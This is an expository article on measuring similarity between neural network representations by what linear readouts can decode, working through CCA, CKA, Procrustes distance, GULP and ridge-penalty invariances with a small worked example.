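# Comparing neural network representations by what linear readouts can decode

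## Representations, linear readouts and the differences a measure ignores

A neural network passes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces one number, its activation, for each input. Researchers compare these activations across networks for many purposes. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) asked in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* whether networks of the same design learn similar things from different random starting weights, and whether the layers of one design correspond to the layers of another. Neuroscientists similarly compare artificial networks with brain recordings. These comparisons require a measure of how similar two sets of activations are, and *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), covers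 dozens of them.

One family of candidate measures compares what a simple predictor can extract from each network. Suppose we fit the same kind of predictor to each network's activations, for the same task. If the two predictors' outputs agree across many tasks, the networks hold much the same information in about equally accessible form.

A layer's representation of M inputs is the matrix X of its activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Researchers usually centre X first by subtracting each column's mean, so that adding a constant to a unit's activations makes no difference. The second network must receive the same inputs, though its layer may have more or fewer units. The choice of inputs can greatly affect the result. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) scored speech models on how well they recover the acoustic arrangement of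 vowels. Trained models beat plain spectral features by 0.0545, but changing which vowel categories were compared moved that gap by 0.146 on average.

A small example needs four inputs and three features, each of which splits the inputs two against two:

p = (1, 1, −1, −1)
q = (1, −1, 1, −1)
r = (1, −1, −1, 1)

If the inputs are a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle, then p is colour, q is shape, and r separates the red square and the blue circle from the other two. Three networks have two units each.

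| | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Representation 1 | √0.9·p | √0.1·q |
| Representation 2 | √0.1·p | √0.9·q |
| Representation 3 | √0.9·p | √0.1·r |

Every column sums to zero, so the matrices are centred. The features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so a unit carrying √0.9·p has variance 0.9 and each representation has a total variance of 1. The four inputs are the whole population, so there is no sampling error. Representations 1 and 2 carry the same features at different strengths, while representations 1 and 3 share only the strong feature.

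### Linear readouts and ridge regression

A target z assigns one value to each input, and a readout predicts the target from the representation. A linear readout gives each unit a weight and adds up the weighted activations, so its predictions for all the inputs form the vector Xw. Machine learning researchers call this a linear probe. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) treats the readout as a simplified neural circuit, in which the weights are synapses and the prediction is the firing rate of the receiving cell.

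Ordinary least squares picks the weights with the smallest mean squared error. Suppose the target is p, the colour. In representation 1 a weight of 1/√0.9 on the first unit, about 1.05, recovers p exactly. In representation 2 the recovery is exact as well, but the weight has to be 1/√0.1, about 3.16. To least squares this is all one. Ridge regression adds a cost on the weights, and minimises

(1/M)‖z − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

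where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries and the positive number λ sets the price of weight. This is a bowl-shaped function of w, and at its lowest point the gradient is zero. That condition reads (C + λI)w = Xᵀz/M, which gives the solution

w* = (C + λI)⁻¹Xᵀz/M

with C = XᵀX/M the covariance matrix of the units and I the identity matrix. In representation 1, for instance, C has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

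*A Risk Comparison of Ordinary Least Squares vs Ridge Regression* (2011) sets out the standard result that, along a direction of variance v, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weight by v/(v + λ). Weights barely change along directions whose variance is much larger than λ, and shrink towards zero along directions whose variance is much smaller. With λ = 0.1, the best readout of colour from representation 1 predicts 0.9·p, since 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. The best readout from representation 2 predicts only 0.5·p, since 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5. Both representations contain the same information, but the predictions differ because reading colour from representation 2 takes larger weights, which ridge regression penalises more. A "reader" is whatever uses a representation downstream, modelled as a family of readouts together with a penalty on their weights. Least squares and ridge regression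 are different readers, and so are two ridge regressions with different λ.

### Rotations, rescalings and invertible maps

Subtracting one matrix from the other, entry by entry, fails as a comparison even when the two layers have the same number of units, because the first unit of one network has no particular connection with the first unit of the other. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) gives the simplest case. A representation with its columns reordered should count as the same representation, since the order of units is arbitrary, but the Euclidean distance between the old matrix and the new one is almost never zero.

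Reordering units is the mildest of several changes that can leave a network's behaviour unchanged. A rotation multiplies X by a matrix Q with QᵀQ = I (reflections also meet this condition). Rotating representation 1 by 45 degrees changes its units to (0.89, 0.45, −0.45, −0.89) and (−0.45, −0.89, 0.89, 0.45). Neither unit now carries colour or shape alone, but all the distances and angles between the four inputs are unchanged. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, applies such rotations inside language models and adjusts the neighbouring weights to match, so that every input still produces the same output. Some model designs allow any rotation, while others allow only rotations that keep one particular direction fixed. Statistics that depend on the coordinates can still change. In one of Karasan's tests, a standard procedure for counting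 a representation's meaningful dimensions returned a different count for 1,141 of 1,200 texts, though the model and the spectrum of variances were identical.

A uniform rescaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number. It preserves angles and stretches all distances alike.

An arbitrary invertible linear map, X → XA, can also stretch some directions and shrink others. If the next layer applies weights W, replacing them with A⁻¹W undoes the map. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, inserted such maps into a small network trained on images of digits and corrected the final classifier to match. All the predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of activation vectors changed by 0.13 on average. The ten nearest neighbours of an input before and after the change had a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.72, or roughly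 eight neighbours in common. In the running example, dividing the first unit by three and tripling the second is an invertible map that turns representation 1 into representation 2. No linear map turns representation 1 into representation 3, because no linear combination of p and q gives r.

A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying the transformation to a representation leaves the measured similarity unchanged. Klabunde and colleagues require a measure to be invariant to exactly those transformations that one regards as leaving representations equivalent. Every measure therefore involves a choice about which differences to ignore. Even matching units one to one ignores their order and counts every other difference. This can be the right choice when individual axes carry meaning, as in the word embeddings Klabunde and colleagues mention, where an axis is built to run from "bright"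 to "dark" and a rotation would destroy its meaning. For a similar reason, Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, designed their measure to preserve the tuning of single units.

Researchers have mainly disagreed about whether a measure should ignore invertible linear maps. Kornblith and colleagues credit Raghu and co-workers (2017) with the argument that it should, because the next layer can undo any such map, so the map does not appear to change how the network operates. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) also treats this invariance as the natural one, because of what can in principle be identified about a model. Kornblith and colleagues thought it too permissive. When representations have as many independent units as inputs, an invertible linear map can turn any one into any other, so every comparison gives a perfect score. (Centring removes one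 dimension, so three independent units are already enough for four inputs.) They also pointed out that training is sensitive to scale. Gradient descent on a linear model converges first along the directions of greatest variance, so a model trained on representation 1 would learn colour before shape, and one trained on representation 2 would learn shape before colour. Finally, networks trained from different starting weights develop similar large principal components, which suggests that a feature's strength is not just a result of the choice of coordinates.

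The objection about the number of units is practical, and using more inputs would answer it. The other two are harder to answer, but they change the premise of the case for invariance more than they refute it. The difference between a strong feature and a weak one does not matter if the next layer can take on any weights equally easily, but it does matter if that layer learns its weights by gradual training. The two sides in effect assume different kinds of next layer, so it is perhaps not surprising that Khaous and Wisniewski find the choice of measure still open after a decade.

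### Three common measures, and what makes a distance

Three measures are common in this literature. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of units in each network that correlates most strongly with a weighted sum in the other, then repeats this for further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The CCA score used here is the average of the squared correlations. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) makes a table for each network of the inner products between its activation vectors for different inputs, then takes the cosine of the angle between the two tables. Procrustes distance is the Euclidean distance between two representations after one is rotated or reflected to match the other as closely as possible.

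| | Ignores rotations and reflections | Ignores uniform rescaling | Ignores every invertible linear map | Obeys the triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CKA | yes | yes | no | no |
| Procrustes distance | yes | no | no | yes |

Procrustes distance is sensitive to the overall size of the representations, but measuring the angle that remains after alignment, instead of the distance, removes this sensitivity. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023) describe this variant in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*.

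The last column separates similarity scores from distances. A similarity measure need only rise as two representations become more alike. A distance must be zero exactly when the two are equivalent, must not depend on their order, and must obey the triangle inequality, which says that the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Suppose network A has a single unit carrying p, network C has a single unit carrying q, and network B has one unit for each at equal strength. CKA is 0.71 between A and B, 0.71 between B and C, and 0 between A and C. If one minus CKA is used as a distance, B is 0.29 from each of the others, but A and C are 1 apart, far more than the 0.58 that the triangle inequality allows. Williams and colleagues care about the inequality because clustering relies on it. An algorithm that groups A with B and B with C needs some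 assurance that A and C are not far apart. Taking the arccosine of CKA fixes the problem, because the resulting angles (45, 45 and 90 degrees) satisfy the inequality. Williams and colleagues repair the average canonical correlation in the same way.

### Letting a reader decide what to ignore

Each of these measures assumes that certain transformations are harmless. *GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) counts two representations as similar if and only if they are equally useful as inputs to downstream linear prediction tasks. More generally, one can choose a type of readout and ignore exactly those differences between representations that do not affect it. The choice of readout then determines the invariances, so nobody has to justify each one separately.

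After a rotation, a readout can make the same predictions with rotated weights of the same length, so neither least squares nor ridge regression is affected. An invertible linear map also leaves least squares predictions unchanged, because the weights can be adjusted to compensate. It generally does change ridge predictions, because the adjusted weights may be longer and ridge regression penalises their squared length. For example, reading colour takes three times as much weight in representation 2 as in representation 1, so the penalty is nine times as large. Uniform rescaling also changes ridge predictions if λ stays fixed, which is why GULP, the distance that Boix-Adserà and colleagues build from ridge readouts, first scales each representation to a total variance of 1. Harvey and colleagues observe that the invariances of the popular measures closely match the changes that leave decoding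 accuracy unaffected. They treat decoding accuracy only as a proxy for what a network does, and whether it should set the standard is disputed.

Under the proposal, whether representation 1 is more like representation 2 or representation 3 depends on how strongly the readout's weights are penalised and which targets it has to predict. Least squares, which does not penalise weights, makes identical predictions from representations 1 and 2 for every possible target, but cannot predict shape from representation 3. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, the best readout of shape from representation 1 reaches only 0.5·q, so less is lost by switching to representation 3, where colour is as easy to decode as in representation 1.

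## Choosing the readout and its penalty

Harvey and colleagues group a range of linear readouts, including least squares and ridge regression, into a single family with one formula for their predictions. One can use this formula to prove which differences between representations have no effect on each readout's predictions.

### One objective for a family of readers

For a target z, the reader chooses the weights w that maximise

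(1/M)zᵀXw − ½wᵀG(X)w

The first term is the covariance between the target and the prediction Xw. The second is a cost, and the penalty function G turns a representation into the symmetric positive definite matrix that sets this cost. Harvey and colleagues mostly use

G = aC + bI

where C is again the covariance matrix of the units and a and b are non-negative numbers. Multiplying out gives

wᵀGw = (a/M)‖Xw‖² + b‖w‖²

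so a is a price on the activity of the output and b is a price on the weights. In the neural reading, a stands for the energy a cell spends on firing, and b for the resources needed to build and maintain strong synapses.

Ridge regression is the member of this family with a = 1 and b = λ. Its squared error expands to ‖z‖²/M − (2/M)zᵀXw + wᵀCw, and the first term does not depend on w, so minimising the ridge objective is the same as maximising the objective above. The more general form is useful when the size of the prediction matters as well as its accuracy, for instance when the receiving cell is noisy and a larger signal is easier to detect.

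Setting the gradient Xᵀz/M − Gw to zero, as for ridge regression, gives the optimal weights and the predictions they make:

w* = G⁻¹Xᵀz/M

Xw* = Kz, with K = XG⁻¹Xᵀ/M

Multiplying any target by the prediction matrix K gives the readout's best prediction of that target. K has one row and one column per input, however many units the layer has, so matrices from layers of different widths can be subtracted directly.

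Along a principal component where the activations have variance v, G multiplies by av + b, and K multiplies the matching part of the target by v/(av + b). The values of v/(av + b) are the eigenvalues of K. Doubling both a and b halves every eigenvalue, so apart from overall scale only the ratio of b to a matters. In the running example, the principal components are the features themselves, and the table gives the eigenvalues along p, q and r (colour, shape and the third feature).

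| Reader | Representation 1 | Representation 2 | Representation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (a = 1, b = 0) | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 (a = 1, b = 0.1) | 0.9, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.9, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0.5 |
| Weight cost only (a = 0, b = 1) | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0.9, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0.1 |

The representations are the same in every row, and only the readout penalty changes. Representation 1 has the same matrix as representation 2 in the top row, but in the bottom row it is far from representation 2 and very close to representation 3.

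### From the penalty to the invariance

Suppose an invertible matrix A turns X into XA. The covariance matrix becomes AᵀCA. If weights are free (b = 0), the new prediction matrix is

XA(aAᵀCA)⁻¹AᵀXᵀ/M = X(aC)⁻¹Xᵀ/M

because A cancels against its inverse on both sides. So K is the same after any invertible linear map. (If C has no inverse, one first drops the directions in which the activations do not vary.) What remains in K is only the set of patterns that some weighted sum of units can produce.

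With b above zero the cancellation generally fails, because the bI in G does not change along with C. It still works for a rotation or reflection Q. Since QᵀQ = I,

aQᵀCQ + bI = Qᵀ(aC + bI)Q

and the factors of Q cancel as before. No other invertible map of the units leaves K unchanged for every representation. When b is positive, v/(av + b) rises strictly with v, so one can work back from the eigenvalues of K to the variances, and from there to all the inner products between activation vectors. Those inner products fix a representation up to rotation and reflection. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove the corresponding result for GULP. With λ above zero, the distance between two normalised representations is zero only if a rotation or reflection turns one into the other.

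If a is positive, multiplying all activations by s has the same effect on K as dividing b by s², because larger activations need smaller weights to produce the same output. For example, doubling the activations of representation 1 moves its ridge eigenvalues from 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.97 and 0.8. GULP removes this effect by scaling representations to a total variance of 1. A weight penalty that grows with the total variance also removes it. If a = 0, rescaling multiplies all of K by s², which does not change a score that uses only the angle between two prediction matrices.

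In general, an invertible map A changes only the penalty on predictions, because the readout A⁻¹w on XA gives the same predictions as w on X. The comparison is unaffected by A if, for every limit on the penalty, replacing w with A⁻¹w maps the readouts allowed on X onto those allowed on XA. The activity penalty depends only on the predictions, so it meets this condition for every A, and only the penalty on weights can break an invariance.

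Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, prove a version of this rule for learners, including neural networks, that multiply their inputs by adjustable weights. If there is no penalty and the optimum is unique, applying any invertible linear map to the inputs leaves the learner's output unchanged. A squared penalty narrows this guarantee to rotations and reflections. With a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, as in the lasso, reordering the input coordinates still leaves the output unchanged, but some rotations can change it.

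The geometry explains the last result. With a squared penalty the affordable weights fill a ball, which any rotation maps onto itself. With an absolute-value penalty they fill a diamond whose corners lie on the axes. A linear map that preserves the diamond has to send corners to corners, so it can only permute units and flip their signs. Reading colour exactly from representation 1 takes a single weight of 1.05. After the 45-degree rotation it takes two weights of size 0.75. The sum of squares is 1.11 in both cases, but the sum of absolute values rises from 1.05 to 1.49. (The lasso's predictions are not a linear function of the target, so it has no prediction matrix K.)

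According to *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024), a rotation-invariant algorithm has the same loss on every rotated version of a problem, so it cannot take advantage of a target that depends on only a few units. *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023) reports that logistic regression with an absolute-value penalty needs a number of examples that grows with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. For rotation-invariant methods, including logistic regression with a squared penalty, the number of examples needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant features. If single units carry meaning and the downstream system can exploit this, the lasso is probably the better model of that system.

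Many readouts do not favor single units in this way. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) proves that a single layer trained by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) from zero weights is rotation invariant. Brugiapaglia and colleagues extend the result to deeper networks trained by gradient descent from random weights, provided the distribution of the first layer's starting weights is the same in every direction.

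They also tested the effect of this indifference in practice. They trained networks to accept two-letter words with matching letters, leaving Y and Z out of the training words, and then had the networks rate YY and YZ. When swapping Y for Z amounted to an orthogonal map of the input vectors, the networks showed no sign of preferring YY. With an encoding that lacked this symmetry, the networks partly succeeded. They were trained with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight separately. The theorem for general rotations doesn't cover Adam, so the result is somewhat more reassuring than a test that only confirmed the proof.

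A comparison that uses a squared penalty can still ignore important differences. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) gives the example of shuffling an image's pixels. The shuffle is an orthogonal map, so it leaves CKA unchanged, but it destroys the spatial structure that makes the image usable. The paper compares networks by stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trainable layer. This layer applies the same linear map at every image position, so it cannot undo the shuffle. Here too, the choice of readout determines which transformations the comparison ignores, and this readout is better suited to images.

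Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, argue that every measure's invariances implicitly define such a family of predictors, and that researchers should choose the family openly. They measure how well one representation can be reconstructed from another, allowing only rotations, then rotations with uniform rescaling, then any linear map plus a constant. Across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision models, similarity rose at each step for every pair. This order is guaranteed, because a larger set of maps always contains a fit at least as good.

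That order does not hold for agreement between predictions. Moving from the ridge readout to least squares makes representations 1 and 2 identical, but it widens the gap between representations 1 and 3 on shape from 0.5 to 1. A more capable readout can undo a difference in feature strength, but it can also make full use of a weak feature that one of the networks lacks.

### When weights are free

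At λ = 0, a linear readout can amplify weak directions without penalty. Suppose representation 1 gains a third unit carrying 0.001·r, and representation 3 gains a third unit carrying 0.001·q. Least squares then gives both representations eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 1, even though decoding from the new units requires weights of 1,000. With λ = 0.1, the eigenvalue from each new unit is about 0.00001, and the two representations remain distinct.

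Kornblith and colleagues object to invariance under invertible linear maps because of the general form of this problem. If two matrices X and Y have as many independent units as inputs, they can be extended to square invertible matrices X′ and Y′ by adding rows. The map A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible and takes X to Y, so a measure with this invariance must give X and Y the same score against any third representation. The prediction matrix K becomes the identity (less the mean, for centred data) for both networks, because least squares can fit every target exactly from either one, even if one of them is untrained.

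Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional networks have layers with more units than the training set has images, so a comparison could need more data than training did. They add that such a measure gives two networks the same score whether they match only in their large principal components or only in their small ones.

They also tested the measures on networks of the same design trained from different starting weights, where the layer most similar to a given layer should be its counterpart. Among ten convolutional networks, CKA found the counterpart 99.3% of the time and the mean squared CCA score 10.6%. The results were closer for transformers, the design behind most language models. That comparison used 75,804 tokens, far more than a layer has units, and measured activations at four points in each sublayer. CCA was right 88% to 95% of the time and linear CKA 74% to 96%.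 This suggests that much of CCA's error comes from having too few inputs per unit, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues see a related effect as λ falls. They compared fully connected networks of various widths and depths on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. At λ = 10⁻², networks of similar depth grouped together. At λ = 10⁻⁶, the distances mostly reflected the rank of the activation matrix (the number of independent directions it contains), and wide, shallow networks were furthest apart.

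### When weights are expensive

Once λ is much larger than every variance in C, the matrix C + λI is nearly λI, and the optimal weights satisfy

λw* ≈ Xᵀz/M

Each unit's weight is then proportional to its own covariance with the target and doesn't depend on the other units. After this rescaling, the ridge reader becomes the reader with a = 0 and b = 1. For representation 1, the eigenvalue for colour is 1.8 times that for shape at λ = 0.1, 5.2 times at λ = 1, and 8.3 times at λ = 10. As λ increases, this ratio approaches 9, the ratio of the two variances.

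A readout with only a weight penalty does not correct for correlated units. Suppose a network has two identical copies of representation 1's colour unit. Least squares can split the weight between them and make the same predictions as it would with one copy. The readout with only a weight penalty gives each copy the full weight, so its prediction of colour doubles. It therefore treats a repeated signal as a stronger one, which may be right for a circuit that simply adds up its inputs but is wrong for one that learns to discount repeated evidence.

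CCA is an average over random targets for a readout with no penalty, and CKA is one for a readout with a heavy penalty. Kornblith and colleagues had already noticed that canonical ridge, a regularised form of CCA, moves from CCA to CKA when suitably normalised, as its penalty rises from zero to infinity.

### Setting λ from the reader's data and noise

Kornblith and colleagues nevertheless decided against canonical ridge. They expected that choosing the penalty by cross-validation would take a lot of computation and give answers biased by the sample size, and they thought that regularisation "makes the meaning of 'similarity' more ambiguous". Boix-Adserà and colleagues reply that similarity gets its meaning from the prediction problem, and that varying λ lets researchers compare networks at different resolutions. This addresses the ambiguity, but a researcher who wants a single number still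 has to choose λ.

One can derive it from a description of the reader. Suppose the reader learns from n labelled examples. Each label is y = xᵀw + ε, where x is the activation vector and ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ². Before seeing any labels, the reader expects each weight to be Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ², independently of the others. By Bayes' rule, the most probable weights minimise

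(1/2σ²) Σ(y − xᵀw)² + (1/2τ²)‖w‖²

Multiplying by 2σ²/n does not move the minimum, and gives

(1/n) Σ(y − xᵀw)² + (σ²/(nτ²))‖w‖²

This is ridge regression with λ = σ²/(nτ²). Noisier labels raise the penalty, and more examples or larger expected weights lower it.

For a representation with total variance 1, the expected variance of the signal xᵀw is τ², so λ is the ratio of noise to signal divided by the number of examples. A reader with ten examples and as much noise as signal has λ = 0.1. With a thousand examples, λ falls to 0.001, and the eigenvalues of representation 1 become 0.999 and 0.990. Representations 1 and 2 are then almost interchangeable, though they differed clearly with ten examples. Part of the dispute over invertible linear maps is therefore about how much data the next reader has.

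The n in this formula is separate from M, the number of inputs on which a researcher compares the networks. Raising M improves the estimate of the comparison without changing the reader. The formula doesn't fully capture learning from few examples, because K uses the covariance across all M inputs, while a real reader fitted to ten examples would also make errors that depend on which ten were used.

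The derivation also assumes a prior in which readout weights have the same expected size in every direction of activation space. This assumption produces the squared penalty, which makes the comparison invariant to rotations. If the prior instead allows larger weights along weaker directions, with covariance τ²C⁻¹, the penalty becomes λwᵀCw. This penalty depends only on the size of the readout's output, so the comparison is again invariant to every invertible linear map. The amount of data can determine how large λ should be, but whether reading weak features should carry a larger penalty depends on the prior.

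## Choosing the tasks, and how CKA and CCA average over them

Even with the penalty fixed, the similarity of two representations depends on which targets we compare them on and how heavily we weight each one. For example, representations 1 and 3 agree on colour but not on shape.

### Similarity on one target

For a target z, the best readout from X predicts K_X z and the best readout from Y predicts K_Y z. Harvey and colleagues call the inner product of these two vectors the decoding similarity. Since prediction matrices are symmetric, it equals

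(K_X z)ᵀ(K_Y z) = zᵀK_X K_Y z

The value is high when the two sets of predictions rise and fall together across the inputs, and it grows with the size of the predictions. For colour, scaled to unit length, the ridge reader with λ = 0.1 gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 between representations 1 and 2, and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 between representations 1 and 3. For shape, the values are 0.45 and 0. Dividing by the lengths of the two prediction vectors gives the cosine of the angle between them, which doesn't depend on their lengths and is 1 for both pairs on colour.

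A single target makes sense when a researcher has a specific hypothesis, for example that two brain areas carry colour in the same way. But the result can depend heavily on the task. A poster by Harvey and colleagues compares one pair of systems on two tasks, decoding colour and telling animate from inanimate things. The cosine is 0.82 on one task and 0.63 on the other, while the pair's CKA score is 0.7. Many representations also serve several purposes. The edges and textures extracted by early visual processing help with classifying objects, segmenting images and compressing them, so no single target represents all their uses.

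### The best and the worst target

One way to cover many targets is to look for the extremes. The search has to hold the length of z fixed, because a longer target gives larger predictions. Harvey and colleagues prove that, over all targets of unit length, the highest and lowest decoding similarities are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of

½(K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X)

The proof splits the product K_X K_Y into a symmetric part, which is the matrix above, and an antisymmetric part S, for which Sᵀ = −S. Since zᵀSz is a scalar, it equals its transpose, −zᵀSz, so it must be zero. Only the symmetric part therefore contributes to zᵀK_X K_Y z, whose extreme values over unit vectors z are the extreme eigenvalues of that part.

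In the running example, all the prediction matrices have the same eigenvectors, so their eigenvalues multiply. The best case is 0.45 for representations 1 and 2 and 0.81 for representations 1 and 3. The worst case is 0 for both pairs.

The worst-case decoding similarity is almost always zero or less. If a linear readout from either representation cannot predict any part of a target z, then K_X z or K_Y z is zero, and so is the decoding similarity. Centring guarantees that the constant is such a target, because the columns of X then sum to zero and a readout without an intercept cannot predict any part of a constant. Excluding the constant rarely helps. A layer with 512 units can produce at most 512 independent patterns across 1,000 images, which leaves at least 487 other independent targets that a linear readout cannot predict at all.

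The worst case can also be negative. Suppose the first network has a single unit carrying p, the second has a single unit carrying (p + q)/√2, and the target is p − 2q. The least-squares prediction is p from the first network and −(p + q)/2 from the second. With the target scaled to unit length, the similarity is −0.1, although the two units have a correlation of 0.71. A negative value means that the readouts disagree in sign for some target, which may be one that nobody needs to predict.

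The target on which two representations are most or least similar can be more informative than the similarity score for that target. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2025), in *Constructing Representational Similarity Metrics Through Linear Decoding*, compared the penultimate layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, with brain-scan recordings from one person's V4, an area of the visual cortex. They searched for the target on which the two were least similar across 1,000 photographs. This target roughly sorted the photographs by colour or by semantic features, and they describe it as only somewhat interpretable.

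Comparing predictions by their difference avoids the problem with unreadable targets, because a target that neither network can predict adds nothing. The maximum length of (K_X − K_Y)z over unit targets z is the largest absolute eigenvalue of K_X − K_Y, called its operator norm. With λ = 0.1, the norm is 0.4 for representations 1 and 2 and 0.5 for representations 1 and 3.

### Averaging over a distribution of targets

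The alternative to searching for an extreme is to draw z at random from some distribution and take the expected similarity. All that matters about the distribution is the matrix

K_z = E[zzᵀ]

Its entry for inputs i and j is the average product of the target's values at those two inputs. For targets that average zero at every input, K_z is their covariance matrix. To see why nothing else matters, note that a number equals its own transpose, so

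zᵀK_X K_Y z = zᵀK_Y K_X z = Tr(K_X zzᵀ K_Y)

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The last step uses the fact that moving a factor from one end of a product to the other leaves the trace unchanged. The trace is linear, so taking expectations replaces zzᵀ with K_z:

E⟨Xw*, Yv*⟩ = Tr(K_X K_z K_Y)

Two sets of tasks may look nothing alike, but if they have the same K_z they give the same average similarity.

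The simplest choice is K_z = I, which describes white-noise targets: the values have unit variance and are uncorrelated across inputs. The average similarity becomes

E⟨Xw*, Yv*⟩ = Tr(K_X K_Y)

The same steps work for the distance. The squared length of (K_X − K_Y)z is Tr((K_X − K_Y)zzᵀ(K_X − K_Y)), and averaging gives

E‖Xw* − Yv*‖² = Tr((K_X − K_Y)²) = ‖K_X − K_Y‖²_F

where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. So the average over infinitely many random tasks needs no sampling, and it is just the ordinary Euclidean distance between two matrices. For ridge readouts this is the square of the GULP distance.

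The targets need not be Gaussian. Labelling each input +1 or −1 by coin toss also gives K_z = I, and with four inputs one can check the result by hand. This example uses representations 1 and 2 and the reader penalised only for its weights, with b = 1. Of the 16 possible labellings, four follow colour or shape, and each gives an inner product of 0.36. Eight single out one input, and each gives 0.18. The other four follow the third feature or give every input the same label, and each gives 0. The average is 0.18, which equals Tr(K_X K_Y) = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9.

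### CKA and CCA as averages

Linear CKA follows from white-noise targets and a readout that pays only for its weights. With G = bI, the prediction matrix is K_X = XXᵀ/(bM), which is the table of inner products between activation vectors up to a constant. To get a score between 0 and 1, one divides the average similarity of X and Y by the geometric mean of each representation's average similarity with itself:

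Tr(K_X K_Y) / (‖K_X‖_F ‖K_Y‖_F) = Tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / (‖XXᵀ‖_F ‖YYᵀ‖_F)

The constants b and M cancel, and the right-hand side is the formula for linear CKA that Kornblith and colleagues use.

For CCA, the penalty falls on the output alone, so G = C and the readout is least squares. The prediction matrix X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ is then the projection onto all the patterns that weighted sums of the units can produce. If the columns of Q_X are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those patterns, then K_X = Q_X Q_Xᵀ, and

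Tr(K_X K_Y) = ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖²_F = ρ₁² + ρ₂² + …

The ρ's are the singular values of Q_YᵀQ_X, which are the canonical correlations. If each network has N independent units, its projection K has ‖K‖²_F = N, so the normalised average similarity is the mean of the squared canonical correlations.

The two formulas differ slightly when the networks have unequal widths. Kornblith and colleagues divide the sum by the smaller width, while the normalisation above divides it by the geometric mean of the widths. A network with one unit carrying colour scores 1 against representation 1 under their formula, because representation 1 contains all the information in that unit. It scores 0.71 under the normalised average, because representation 1 also supports readouts of shape.

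Both scores are ratios of averages, so they can differ from the average of the cosines on individual tasks. With the weight-only reader, representations 1 and 2 have a cosine of 1 on both colour and shape. Their average cosine over the 12 labellings that readouts can decode from them at all is 0.48, but their CKA is 0.22. CKA depends mostly on the tasks where the readouts make large predictions. Representation 1 gives large predictions for colour and small ones for shape, and representation 2 does the reverse, so their total overlap is small.

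CCA gives 1 for representations 1 and 2 and (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 for representations 1 and 3. CKA gives 0.18/0.82 = 0.22 and 0.81/0.82 = 0.99, which reverses the ranking. The activations and the distribution of tasks are the same for both measures, but the implied reader is different. CKA's reader hardly uses the weak feature, so the score barely drops when representation 3 has the wrong one.

### Between the two scores

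Williams and colleagues had already proposed a family of measures running between these extremes. Whitening a representation means rescaling it along its principal components until all of them have the same variance. They mix whitened and raw activations in proportions 1 − α and α, rotate one network's mixture to fit the other's and measure the angle that remains. At α = 0 this angle is the arccosine of the average canonical correlation, and at α = 1 it is the Procrustes angle. Harvey and colleagues apply the same idea to the penalty, with

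G = (1 − α)C + αI

With white-noise targets and normalisation, this version equals the mean squared CCA score at α = 0 and linear CKA at α = 1. Setting α = 0.5 is equivalent to using ridge regression with λ = 1.

| Reader, with white-noise targets | Similarity of 1 and 2 | Similarity of 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares (CCA) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 (α = 0.5) | 0.37 | 0.96 |
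| Weight cost only (CKA) | 0.22 | 0.99 |

The order switches at λ = 0.129, where the weak feature's eigenvalue is half the strong one's and both pairs score 0.8. If the labels contain as much noise as signal, λ is one divided by the number of labelled examples. Representation 1 is then closer to representation 3 for a linear readout trained on seven examples, and closer to representation 2 for one trained on eight. Disagreements between CCA and CKA about real networks can have the same cause. If so, it makes little sense to ask which score is correct without specifying the readout.

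Harvey and colleagues show that the effective number of shared dimensions, a measure from Giaffar and co-workers, is also an average decoding similarity, with G = (Tr(C²)/Tr(C))·I. Comparing a representation with itself gives its participation ratio, (Tr C)²/Tr(C²), which lies between 1 and the number of independent units and is highest when all the variances are equal. Each of the three example representations has a participation ratio of 1.22. Representations 1 and 2 share 0.27 effective dimensions, and representations 1 and 3 share 1.20. Dividing the number of shared dimensions by the geometric mean of the two participation ratios gives CKA again.

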